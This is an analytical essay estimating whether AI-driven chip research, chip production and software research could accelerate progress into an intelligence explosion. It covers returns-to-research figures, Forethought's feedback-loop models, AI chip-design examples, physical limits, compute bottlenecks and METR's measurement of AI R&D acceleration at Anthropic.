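An r of 5 is exceptionally high. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 3.4, which makes r about 0.3. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses values that imply about the same. For maize yields, r is between 0.14 and 0.22. Among the cases where Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity, chips had the least severe diminishing returns. Better chips were so valuable that companies could afford to keep hiring many more researchers, and this hiring was the main reason productivity per researcher fell quickly.

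The figure of 5 is still rough, but the alternative estimates are all well above 1. The result depends partly on which research is counted. When Bloom and colleagues weight each company's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, research effort grew only 8-fold and r is about 7. For Intel alone, it grew 347-fold and r is 2.6. They also measured transistors per chip rather than density, and that number rose partly because chips got bigger. If density doubled every 33 months, as Burg and Ausubel found for Intel's chips, its growth rate was 25 per cent a year and r is about 3.7.

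### Falling productivity and rising growth

Thorstad uses the same 18-fold figure as evidence against an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first. The remaining ideas are harder to find for humans and AI alike, so replacing human researchers with AI would not solve the problem. He argues that even mild diminishing returns seriously slow progress when they compound over many rounds of self-improvement.

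He is right that productivity is falling, and the r of 5 is also right, because the two measure different things. Productivity per researcher measures how much harder the work has become. Growth accelerates if the number of researchers rises faster than the difficulty.

If β is 0.2, doubling transistor counts cuts each researcher's contribution to growth by 13 per cent. If people do the research, their number doesn't change just because chips got better, so growth slows by 13 per cent until companies hire more of them. If AI does the research and the number of AI researchers doubles along with the transistor count, growth becomes 2 × 0.87 = 1.74 times as fast. Diminishing returns compound over many rounds, as Thorstad says, but in this case the number of researchers compounds faster.

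Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold, while the research effort needed to sustain that growth rose 18-fold. If research effort had grown in proportion to transistor counts, it would have far exceeded what was needed. Runaway growth did not occur because better chips created few, if any, additional chip researchers.

So the disagreement is about whether research would grow in proportion to the technology once AI does the research. Thorstad has several other reasons for doubt, some of which bear directly on this question.

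One objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing has brought only linear improvement. But whether improvement looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord points out that a chess player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so progress that is linear in Elo is exponential in the odds of winning. The chip argument also doesn't need smarter AI, because if one computer can run a competent researcher, more computers can run proportionally more of them.

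Bottlenecks are a stronger objection. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of the research and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole becomes at most ten times as fast. The research spending that Bloom and colleagues counted also includes equipment and materials, which AI researchers would still need. If R is proportional to S^a instead of S, where a is less than 1, the growth rate is proportional to S^(aλ−β), and growth accelerates only if r is above 1/a. If chips that are ten times as good only double the effective amount of research, a is 0.3 and the threshold rises to 3.3. Growth would then still accelerate with an r of 5, but not with the 2.6 for Intel.

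If the bottleneck stops R from growing at all, a falls to zero and no value of r is enough for runaway growth. Progress would still be much faster than before as long as the extra researchers had anything left to find.

Thorstad treats diminishing returns as one of several reasons to be sceptical of an explosion, but does not claim that they rule one out. He argues that those who predict sustained acceleration through many orders of magnitude need strong evidence. That seems fair, and four decades of data on one technology are not strong enough. Predicting a shorter burst of acceleration requires much less evidence. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent sceptics co-written by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, argues that a weaker version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety.

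### What saturation does to r

An r of 5 describes the period when transistor counts were growing by 35 per cent a year. TSMC's roadmap implies that density will grow by only about 6 per cent a year until 2029. If research effort is still growing by about 7 per cent, as it did until 2014, then

r ≈ 6 / 7 ≈ 0.9

and the feedback from denser chips to chip research is too weak to make density growth accelerate. This is an illustration and not a measurement, because the research figures end in 2014 and the density figures start a decade later. The next table shows how much it depends on the measure of research effort. The last column uses the recent growth of price-performance, 49 per cent a year, which is 40 per cent when compounded continuously.

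| Research counted by Bloom and colleagues | Growth per year to 2014 | r for transistors per chip to 2014 | r at today's density growth | r at today's price-performance growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by semiconductor patents | 4.8% | 7.3 | 1.3 | 8.3 |
| Main estimate | 6.8% | 5.1 | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| Broad, with less weight on conglomerates | 7.6% | 4.6 | 0.8 | 5.3 |
| Intel only | 13.6% | 2.6 | 0.4 | 2.9 |

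For density, r could be on either side of 1. Dividing one growth rate by the other probably overestimates it, because the division gives the true r only while the technology grows steadily, and density growth has been slowing. When research effort keeps growing but density grows more slowly each year, ideas are getting harder to find faster than the division implies, so r must be lower. A nearby ceiling would look much the same in the data, since the factor (1 − S/K) also shrinks as density approaches K.

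The figures for price-performance probably err in the other direction. Companies that design AI chips have had strong reasons to expand their research faster than 7 per cent a year since 2014. Some of the gain in price-performance also needs no research, as when a manufacturer accepts a lower profit margin. Still, the relevant research would have to be growing by more than 49 per cent a year to bring r below 1. Even if price-performance growth slowed to 10 per cent a year while research grew by 7, r would be about 1.4.

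Price-performance matters more than density for the feedback loop, because it determines how many AI researchers a given budget can run. Density is only one contributor to price-performance, so saturation in density weakens the loop but doesn't necessarily stop it, provided that design, packaging and memory keep improving and don't themselves have an r below 1.

AI researchers could still help chipmakers if r were below 1. If AI suddenly multiplied density research by ten and held it there, with λ at 1 and r at 0.9, density would at first grow ten times as fast. Its next doubling would take 1.7 years instead of 11, the one after that 3.7 years and the third 8.1, so density would rise eightfold in less than 14 years. Physical limits would probably stop this growth well before then, and even the first doubling would take less time than the roughly three years TSMC now takes to get from N2 to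 A14.

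## AI that improves chips and builds more of them

A better chip can speed up research only after it has been designed, manufactured and installed. This takes nearly two years even for a very fast project, and a new chip factory takes three to five years. The hardware feedback loops could eventually become very strong, but these delays make them unlikely to cause a takeoff that lasts only months. If transistors stop improving, AI could still add computing power by building more factories and power plants.

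### Three loops and three kinds of explosion

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods and other software. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the kind of research done at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same number of factories can make better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories, so more chips get made.

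Forethought expects the software loop to start first, then the chip research loop, then the chip production loop. AI companies will probably begin by automating software research because it is their own work and they can collect all the data they need. Chip research is more varied, and its experiments take place in the physical world. Production comes last because it needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

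Earlier loops keep running when later ones start, which gives three kinds of intelligence explosion.

| Kind of explosion | Loops at work | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute | Countries most likely involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | about 50% | 10¹²-fold | United States |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | about 75% | 10¹⁸-fold | United States and chipmaking allies such as Taiwan and the Netherlands |
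| Full-stack | All three | about 90% | 10²³-fold | Also China and the Gulf states |

The percentages assume that AI already does all the relevant work, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

Forethought considers three sequences fairly plausible. In the rapid one, software multiplies effective compute by a million or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens hardware delays so much that growth hardly pauses. In the bumpy one, the software explosion fades after multiplying effective compute by about a thousand, and hardware slowly becomes the main source of growth. In the gradual one, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and accelerates only once AI and robots are building factories, with effective compute eventually doubling every few months or faster. A weak software feedback loop would therefore delay an explosion but not rule it out.

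### From a chip design to installed chips

One turn of the chip-technology loop has three steps:

1. **Design.** A new chip typically takes 18 to 36 months and costs more than $400 million, according to Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor 2.0*. This step ends with tape-out, when the designers send the finished layout to the manufacturer.
2. **First production and testing.** The manufacturer makes the masks and prints the first chips, and engineers check that they work. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, gives an idea of how long this takes. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) report that the company began hiring the team in mid-2024 and reached tape-out about 16 months later, which would be late 2025. OpenAI planned to begin installing the chips by the end of 2026, about a year after that.
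3. **Volume production and installation.** The chips need a data centre. The sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to a gigawatt of power. Operators can build during the first two steps, so construction need not add to the total.

OpenAI says designing Jalapeño took nine months, so the first two steps took about 21 months. With usual design times, they would take two and a half to four years.

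The new chips then have to become a large part of the world's stock. Suppose the stock is 100 units of computing power and would have grown to 250 in the next year, close to the recent pace. If the chips made that year are twice as good as planned, they add 300 units instead of 150, and the stock reaches 400. After a full year of production, total computing power is therefore only 60 per cent higher than it would have been with the planned chips.

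Even if AI could design that chip instantly, each cycle would take about two years, including the year of production. Gaining 60 per cent every two years would add about 26 per cent a year to existing growth. A chip ten times as good as planned would make the stock of computing power 6.4 times as large as otherwise, though not in the first year.

Companies overlap their projects, so they can release a new chip every year even though each takes more than a year to develop. This raises the rate of improvement but doesn't remove the delay, because the people or AI systems designing each chip still have to use older chips to do so.

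Some improvements take much longer than others to reach the factory. Forethought notes that a manufacturer can often start printing a new Nvidia design at once, whereas ASML's customers must first install a new lithography machine. Materials research can take longer still. Forethought argues that AI will automate the quick parts first, and that the resulting progress will help shorten the slow ones.

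### What AI does in chip design now

The best-known early attempt to automate part of chip design led to a long dispute. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI system, later named AlphaChip, could arrange a chip's large blocks at least as well as human experts, in under six hours. The system places one block at a time and learns from a score that rewards short wires and penalises crowding.

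A 2022 study inside Google found that a much older method, simulated annealing, worked better than AlphaChip. It makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements, but early on it also accepts some changes for the worse so that it doesn't get stuck. Outside critics reached similar conclusions in 2023. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*, *Nature* added a warning note to the AlphaChip paper and one of its reviewers withdrew a favourable commentary, though one of the main critics worked for a competitor.

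Google's researchers objected that the critics had used too little computing power, had not pre-trained the system and had tested it on outdated manufacturing processes. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), since revised to answer these objections, reports new tests with about ten times as many data-collection jobs as before, twice the suggested number of training rounds, Google's own pre-trained model and 7-nanometre designs. Simulated annealing and human experts still did better than Google's system, with far fewer resources.

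That is strong evidence against AlphaChip on public test designs, but weaker evidence about Google's own chips, because Google had not released all the data and code by November 2025. In any case, arranging blocks is a small part of designing a chip, and more recent systems do much more of the design work.

Nvidia's Dally says that moving a library of 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells to a new manufacturing process used to take eight engineers about ten months. PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised* quotes him as saying that a program called NVCell now does it overnight on one GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* reports that another system produces circuits he considers bizarre but 20 to 30 per cent better than human designs. Dally also said that checking designs is now the slowest part and that AI is a long way from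 designing a processor alone.

The start-up Verkor has gone furthest towards doing that. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that the company's AI system turned a 219-word description into the complete layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. The processor was about as fast as a budget Intel chip from 2011. A few months later, with newer models, the system took 80 hours to design a chip that compresses a language model's memory record and computes with it directly. It started from a research paper, existing software and about a page of instructions.

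Nobody has manufactured this second chip. Verkor fitted the design to an FPGA, a programmable chip engineers use to test circuits. In an older 16-nanometre process, the design would cover 5.7 square millimetres, compared with 814 for Nvidia's H100. The instructions also told the system to leave out error handling, which a commercial chip needs, and the full test used only very short texts because computing power was limited. Krishna and colleagues say that human review is now the main bottleneck. Careful review is worth the delay, because a set of masks for TSMC's N2 process costs over $30 million and a software update can't correct a finished chip.

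OpenAI's Jalapeño is an example of what AI contributes to the design of a large commercial chip. It went from design to tape-out in nine months, which OpenAI (2026) believes is the fastest ever for an advanced chip of this kind, and OpenAI says its models sped up parts of the work. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) describes an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, explained how the models helped. Engineers optimised components and then gave them to the models, which searched for better settings. Brockman said this saved several weeks and a significant amount of chip area.

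If AI saved only weeks, it explains little of why the chip took nine months instead of the usual year and a half to two years. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* suggests that the work also went faster because OpenAI's partner Broadcom reuses circuits from its earlier chips. AI may have done more to improve the chip than to shorten the schedule. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems, but the company doesn't say how much of this improvement came from AI.

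For selected parts of one language model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Installed chips can run the faster code without any new manufacturing, so this kind of improvement largely avoids hardware delays.

The three main suppliers of chip-design software, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, all sell AI agents, but Downing (2026) notes in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that the older design tools still check the agents' work. People also control the goals. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), AI agents wrote, tested and improved a processor, while a human suggested directions, approved the work and decided when to stop.

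AI will probably make chip design much faster, but the loop will speed up less. If AI cut design from 24 months to three, and first production and testing still took a year, the two steps would take 15 months instead of 36. An eightfold speedup in design would therefore make the two steps together only 2.4 times as fast.

### From a building site to more chips

The chip-production loop starts with building more factories. SemiWiki quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that a new factory takes two to three years to build, with "no shortcuts", and another one to two years to reach full output. TSMC raised its capital spending by about a third in 2026, to between $52 billion and $56 billion, but most of that spending will add to chip output only later. Its new 3-nanometre factories in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan are due to start volume production in 2027 and 2028, and *TSMC Q1 Earnings*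 forecasts that supply will stay tight for about three years.

Even if AI took over all the planning tomorrow, the first additional factories would probably not make many chips for at least three years. To go faster, the industry would need quicker construction methods and more workers, which robots could eventually provide.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow. It combines the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what 402 industries buy from one another, with data on the equipment and buildings each industry needs. Human labour is currently the only input that industry can't manufacture, so if robots replace it, the economy can make everything it needs to expand.

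A single imaginary industry shows the principle. Suppose that each dollar of annual output uses up 50 cents of materials and worn-out equipment, and that producing it requires 60 cents of machinery and buildings. If the industry reinvests everything that is left, its growth rate g satisfies

1 = 0.5 + 0.6g

so g is 0.83 a year, and output doubles in about ten months. If it reinvests only half of the surplus, output doubles in 20 months. With many industries, g is the fastest rate at which all of them can expand together without running short of one another's products.

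Using the real tables, Binder finds that physical output could double roughly every year without new technology, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. Today's economy grows more slowly mainly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, since extra factories would have no workers. Robots also look cheap. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in about six weeks.

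These rates apply only after the economy has shifted to making robots and machinery. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double, and electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Chip factories could easily be slower than the average industry. A table of 402 industries is also too coarse to show that one company makes all the EUV lithography machines, so it may miss the scarcest inputs.

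Energy also limits growth. A solar panel takes time to generate as much energy as was used to make it, and *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* points out that this payback time limits how fast an economy running on solar panels can grow. With a payback time of one year, the number of panels could double at best about every eight months, even if all their energy went into making more panels.

Production might speed up before robots are ready. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill expect a first phase in which AI directs human workers, followed by machines that can build copies of themselves. In the first phase, AI could improve how people build factories, though the number of skilled workers would still limit how many they could build at once.

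### Would the hardware loops accelerate?

Forethought gives the chip-technology loop about a 65 per cent chance of accelerating on its own. It starts with an estimate of about 5 for returns to research (r), then lowers that estimate because AI would supply the thinking but not the laboratories, and because chips are approaching physical limits. It still expects r to stay above 1.

The estimate for the production loop is about 80 per cent, and the reasoning is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so output keeps pace with inputs even if the technology doesn't improve. If the robots also get better, growth accelerates. Scarce minerals could slow growth, but in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. Binder adds that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost would matter little.

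The combined estimates are fairly cautious. If the software and chip-technology loops were independent, the chance that at least one accelerates would be

1 − (0.5 × 0.35) ≈ 83%

and two loops that are each slightly too weak might still accelerate together. Forethought's 75 per cent makes sense if the same problem, such as a shortage of good experiments, could weaken both.

I find the 80 per cent for chip production more convincing than the 65 per cent for chip technology. The case for production rests mainly on the fact that machines can make more machines, whereas the case for technology relies on returns to research from decades when transistors were shrinking quickly. Returns still look high when measured by price-performance, but some of the recent sources of improvement are running out.

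### How far the loops could go

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher, Forethought, calls a rough research note, estimates how much room for improvement each loop has. The estimates are in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

| Loop | Room in orders of magnitude | Main steps in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 | 5 to match the efficiency of human learning, then 4 to 10 beyond it |
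| Chip technology | about 2 with present technology, 6 near the Landauer limit | 200-fold for conventional chips, then the minimum energy for erasing bits |
| Chip production | about 5 on Earth, 9 more in space | 100-fold from a larger share of electricity, 3,000-fold from solar power |

The software figure is the least certain. It rests on the assumptions that training AI as able as the best people will take 10²⁹ operations and that a person learns with about 10²⁴, and on a guess about how far software could surpass the brain.

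For chips, the first two orders of magnitude come from Ho and colleagues' estimate for conventional designs. For gains beyond that, Forethought starts from the Landauer limit, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. An 8-bit operation takes two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it must erase at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10. That gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times today's 10¹³.

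Real circuits would probably fall well short of this because they also erase many intermediate results, and because bits that hold their value reliably need about 90 times the minimum energy. The reliability requirement alone cuts the factor from three million to about 33,000, or from 6.5 to 4.5 orders of magnitude.

The production estimate starts with AI using 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. If that share rose to between 10 and 30 per cent, AI's power supply would grow 100-fold. Part of that growth has already happened. Epoch AI estimates 30 gigawatts for AI data centres at the end of 2025, which is nearly 1 per cent of the world's average generation of about 3,500 gigawatts. The remaining growth is therefore more like 12-fold to 35-fold.

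Forethought then estimates that solar power on Earth could raise energy capture about 3,000-fold, bringing the total gain to 300,000-fold. This is closer to a physical limit than a practical plan. Even 3,000 times today's electricity supply alone would be about 10,000 terawatts. To generate that much, panels that turn a quarter of the light into electricity would have to catch about a quarter of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. The further billionfold gain would come from capturing all of the sun's output in space. Physicists know that output well, but nobody knows whether the collectors could be built.

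A takeoff could be very large without coming near these ceilings. The 200-fold gain for conventional chips and a 12- to 35-fold increase in electricity would together multiply computing power by 2,400 to 7,000.

Forethought also suggests that effective compute could conceivably end up doubling every day or so. One argument is that fruit flies, and therefore their brains, can double in number within days. I give this little weight, because a fruit fly's brain can't run arbitrary software and a chip factory has to control its materials far more precisely than a fly does.

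### If transistors stop shrinking

If transistor density rises only two- to threefold in the decade after TSMC's N2 process, it will reach less than a tenth of the level it would have reached by doubling every two years. But density is only one part of the chip-technology loop, and AI could still improve the other parts, such as circuit design and memory.

The production loop can work without better transistors, because a second factory making the same chips still doubles output. A plateau might make expansion easier, because manufacturers could copy a factory that already works, keep its machines longer and spend less on developing new processes. Operators would also have less reason to replace old chips.

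But if chips don't improve, 100 times as much computing takes 100 times as many chips and 100 times as much power. A plateau would therefore make takeoff depend more on construction, energy and money, which grow slowly at first even if they later grow very fast.

### Experiments, suppliers and tacit knowledge

Sceptics can object that AI can't speed up physical experiments. A wafer spends about three months in a leading-edge factory, so engineers who need to see finished chips before planning the next test can complete only about four rounds a year. AI could run more experiments in parallel, simulate some of them and learn more from each. That could bring a large one-time gain, but each wafer would take just as long to make. The objection is strong for new manufacturing processes and weaker for chip design, where engineers do most of their testing in simulation.

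The small number of suppliers is a more immediate problem. A better design is of little use if TSMC, ASML or the three big memory makers have no spare capacity. High prices give these companies a reason to expand, as TSMC is doing, but they may hesitate because the boom could end before new factories open. Forethought expects a software explosion to concentrate power in the leading company or country, whereas an explosion that needs new chips would give chipmakers influence over its pace.

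Much of the necessary knowledge is also hard to write down. Forethought itself says that chip researchers often pass their skills from master to apprentice, and gives this as a reason AI will automate their work later than software. Companies have begun to collect some of this knowledge. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia has trained language models on the design documents of every GPU it has developed, and junior engineers now ask these models questions they would once have taken to senior colleagues. That helps with what people have written down, but AI would have to learn the rest by watching engineers at work or rediscovering their methods by experiment, which would take time but doesn't seem impossible.

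Some tasks may be impossible to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This argument works for tasks that most people can learn, but it is weaker for jobs like repairing an EUV machine, which only a few specialists can do and workers from other fields can't learn quickly.

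## Takeoff from better software on existing chips

An AI developer can use a better training method on the chips it already owns. If AI could do all the research that produces such methods, software progress might keep accelerating even if nobody made another chip. Transistor limits would then hardly affect the speed of takeoff, except through the number of chips in place when it began. Software progress could keep accelerating this way only if new ideas don't get harder to find too quickly, and if the AI systems doing the research can make progress without ever more computing power for their experiments.

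In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion. To isolate the effect of software, they hold hardware constant from the date when AI can do every task in AI research, though they don't expect hardware to stand still.

### Researchers on a fixed stock of chips

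Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that a developer could run hundreds of thousands of copies on the chips used for training, and they expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. If each copy matched a top researcher, AI would do far more research than people do now. But the first capable systems might need to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand people, until better software reduced the computation needed.

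Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months, and guess that the extra researchers might shorten this to a month or two. To show what could happen next, they use a simple model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double software efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers.

If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the third takes 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months, so progress slows down. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. Progress speeds up when the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two per doubling, and slows down when it grows by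 more. A factor of exactly two corresponds to returns to research (r) of 1. In the two examples, r is about 0.6 and 1.7.

### Estimates of r for software

Eth and Davidson estimate r for software much as Bloom and colleagues did for chips, by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in research effort. For example, across many kinds of algorithm, the median efficiency gain on large problems was 28 per cent a year. American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by roughly 7 per cent a year, so r would be about 4. They warn against relying on this figure, because programmers are a poor measure of the people who improve algorithms. Their other estimates come from Epoch AI.

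| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed for training) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition is the closest to today's leading AI, but its 90 per cent range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, which is consistent with either a fizzle or an explosion. The estimate also measures research effort by the number of researchers in the field, although their average ability may have changed.

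Eth and Davidson then raise r by up to a factor of two because some improvements, such as better fine-tuning, multiply the gains from better training methods. They raise it by perhaps another factor of two to account for new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4. Finally, they cut this range to between 0.5 and 2 because past software progress happened while computing power was growing quickly. Researchers could pick the easy improvements at each new scale of computing, but a fixed stock of chips would provide no new scales.

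The final range for r includes very different outcomes. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.5, the next three take two, four and eight months. If r is 2, growth goes to infinity in about three and a half months, or as far as physical limits allow. Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely", and that nobody can be confident either way. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the adjustments are mostly judgement and move r about as much as the data do.

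Software progress could be fast even if it fizzles. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took one month, software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this to the yearly improvement of leading AI systems in 2025 from software, hardware and spending combined.

### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training and running models, and those tests use chips. If a laboratory has a hundred times as many researchers and the same chips, most of them will be waiting in a queue. Economists describe this kind of dependence with a production function:

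Y = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of research, L is research labour and C is computing power for experiments, all equal to 1 at the start. The weight α sets how much labour matters relative to computing power, and the exponent ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes L^α × C^(1−α), and every tenfold increase in labour speeds up research by the same factor. If ρ is negative, the scarcer input eventually sets a limit on Y.

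The limit follows directly. Hold C at 1 and let L grow. With a negative ρ, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves

Y = (1 − α)^(1/ρ)

With α at ½ and ρ at −0.2, this limit is ½ to the power −5, or 32. The table gives the speed of research for several values of ρ. Its last column shows how much software would improve in the first year if research jumped immediately to the limit, with r at 1.4 and efficiency initially doubling every six months. With no speedup, the same calculation gives a threefold improvement.

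| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour | Software gain in the first year with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2× | 10× | no limit | no limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 32× | about 190-fold |
| −0.5 | 2.3× | 3.3× | 4× | about 13-fold |
| −1 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× | about 6-fold |

If C is fixed, any negative ρ rules out growth that accelerates forever. But a ρ of −0.2 would still allow what most people would call a fast takeoff, while at −1 an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers would only double the pace. With ten times the labour, the rows differ by less than a factor of two, so we can learn little about where the limit lies from experience with modest amounts of AI help.

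There are few direct estimates of ρ for AI research, and forecasters mostly pick a value. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) and *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) both set ρ to 0. That is convenient for small changes, but it assumes there is no ceiling, so we can't use their models to test whether one exists.

### Replies to the bottleneck

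Eth and Davidson's main reply is that C would grow even if the number of chips stayed fixed, because better software would reduce the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm cuts the compute needed to train a model of GPT-3's size to a tenth, researchers can run ten times as many such experiments on the same chips. The formula's limit on Y is proportional to C, so that limit also rises as software improves.

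Better software can speed up research on existing chips if researchers can learn what they need from models of a given ability, but not if they need experiments close in size to the best current model. Developers tend to use efficiency gains to make the best model more capable, so its training run takes up as much of the cluster as before and the number of experiments at that scale doesn't grow. Much of the disagreement about a software explosion is over whether progress depends on these large experiments.

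OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power, which suggests that researchers can learn a lot about large models from small experiments. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* found that some important improvements made the smallest models worse, so a laboratory that relied on small experiments would have rejected those improvements.

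AI researchers could also get more out of each experiment by catching bugs before a run starts, choosing the most informative test, and stopping it as soon as the answer is clear. Learning twice as much from each experiment would double the limit on research speed, just as doubling the number of chips would. Researchers could also turn to work that needs few chips, such as better prompts or the programs that let a model use tools. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI might abandon training altogether and design its successors by hand. That seems far more speculative than the rest, since deep learning replaced earlier attempts to build AI that way. Eth and Davidson accept that all these workarounds could slow progress and lower r, even if they keep progress going.

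Training time is a separate obstacle. A leading model takes months to train, and if every generation needed months, progress could never become arbitrarily fast. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If software becomes 30 times as efficient, they can make a run three times shorter and still have a tenfold gain left for improving the model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes a third as long as the one before, all the runs together would take three months. This satisfies Ord's condition that the steps add up to a finite time, but it requires a 30-fold efficiency gain between runs. Smaller gains would mean a longer delay, and Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

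### METR's measurements at Anthropic

By 2026, AI was doing enough research that people looked for a speedup in practice. The most detailed attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

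The main public measurement uses an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

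METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. It says that other factors probably mattered in late 2025, and that AI can't yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without people. Its result therefore describes human researchers with a lot of AI help, whereas Eth and Davidson's model begins once AI has replaced them.

Readers can't check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR took no payment for the work and disclosed what kind of evidence it had to leave out, which counts in its favour. But the public must still rely almost entirely on METR's account of what caused the speedup.

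Some of the acceleration may be a one-time jump. Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, during the period. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the data quite well. A one-time jump would not compound, so the outlook would be less dramatic, though the faster growth would still be a large change.

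However, OpenAI's models went through a similar acceleration in 2024, when AI was much less useful to researchers. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that each company's progress roughly doubled in speed once, OpenAI's when it introduced reasoning models and Anthropic's in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have benefited a year later from large-scale reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. This would help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. METR offers other explanations, such as that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

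The reinforcement-learning explanation is plausible for the start of the acceleration, which METR attributes partly to causes other than AI. It is harder to judge for the months since, because for that period METR relies on evidence it could not publish.

### Labour or chips

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. More chips could still explain it, because developers also use chips for experiments, and more experiments would speed up research without making any final training run larger.

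Tadepalli argues that this is what one should expect. If AI makes researchers more productive, each chip assigned to experiments becomes more valuable, so a sensible company assigns more of them. In the model Tadepalli uses,

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI doubles labour productivity and the company also doubles its experiment compute, software progress doubles. Labour accounts for 55 per cent of that increase and experiment compute for 45 per cent. Applying the same split to METR's 80 per cent reduces AI's share to 44 per cent and attributes the other 36 per cent to experiment compute.

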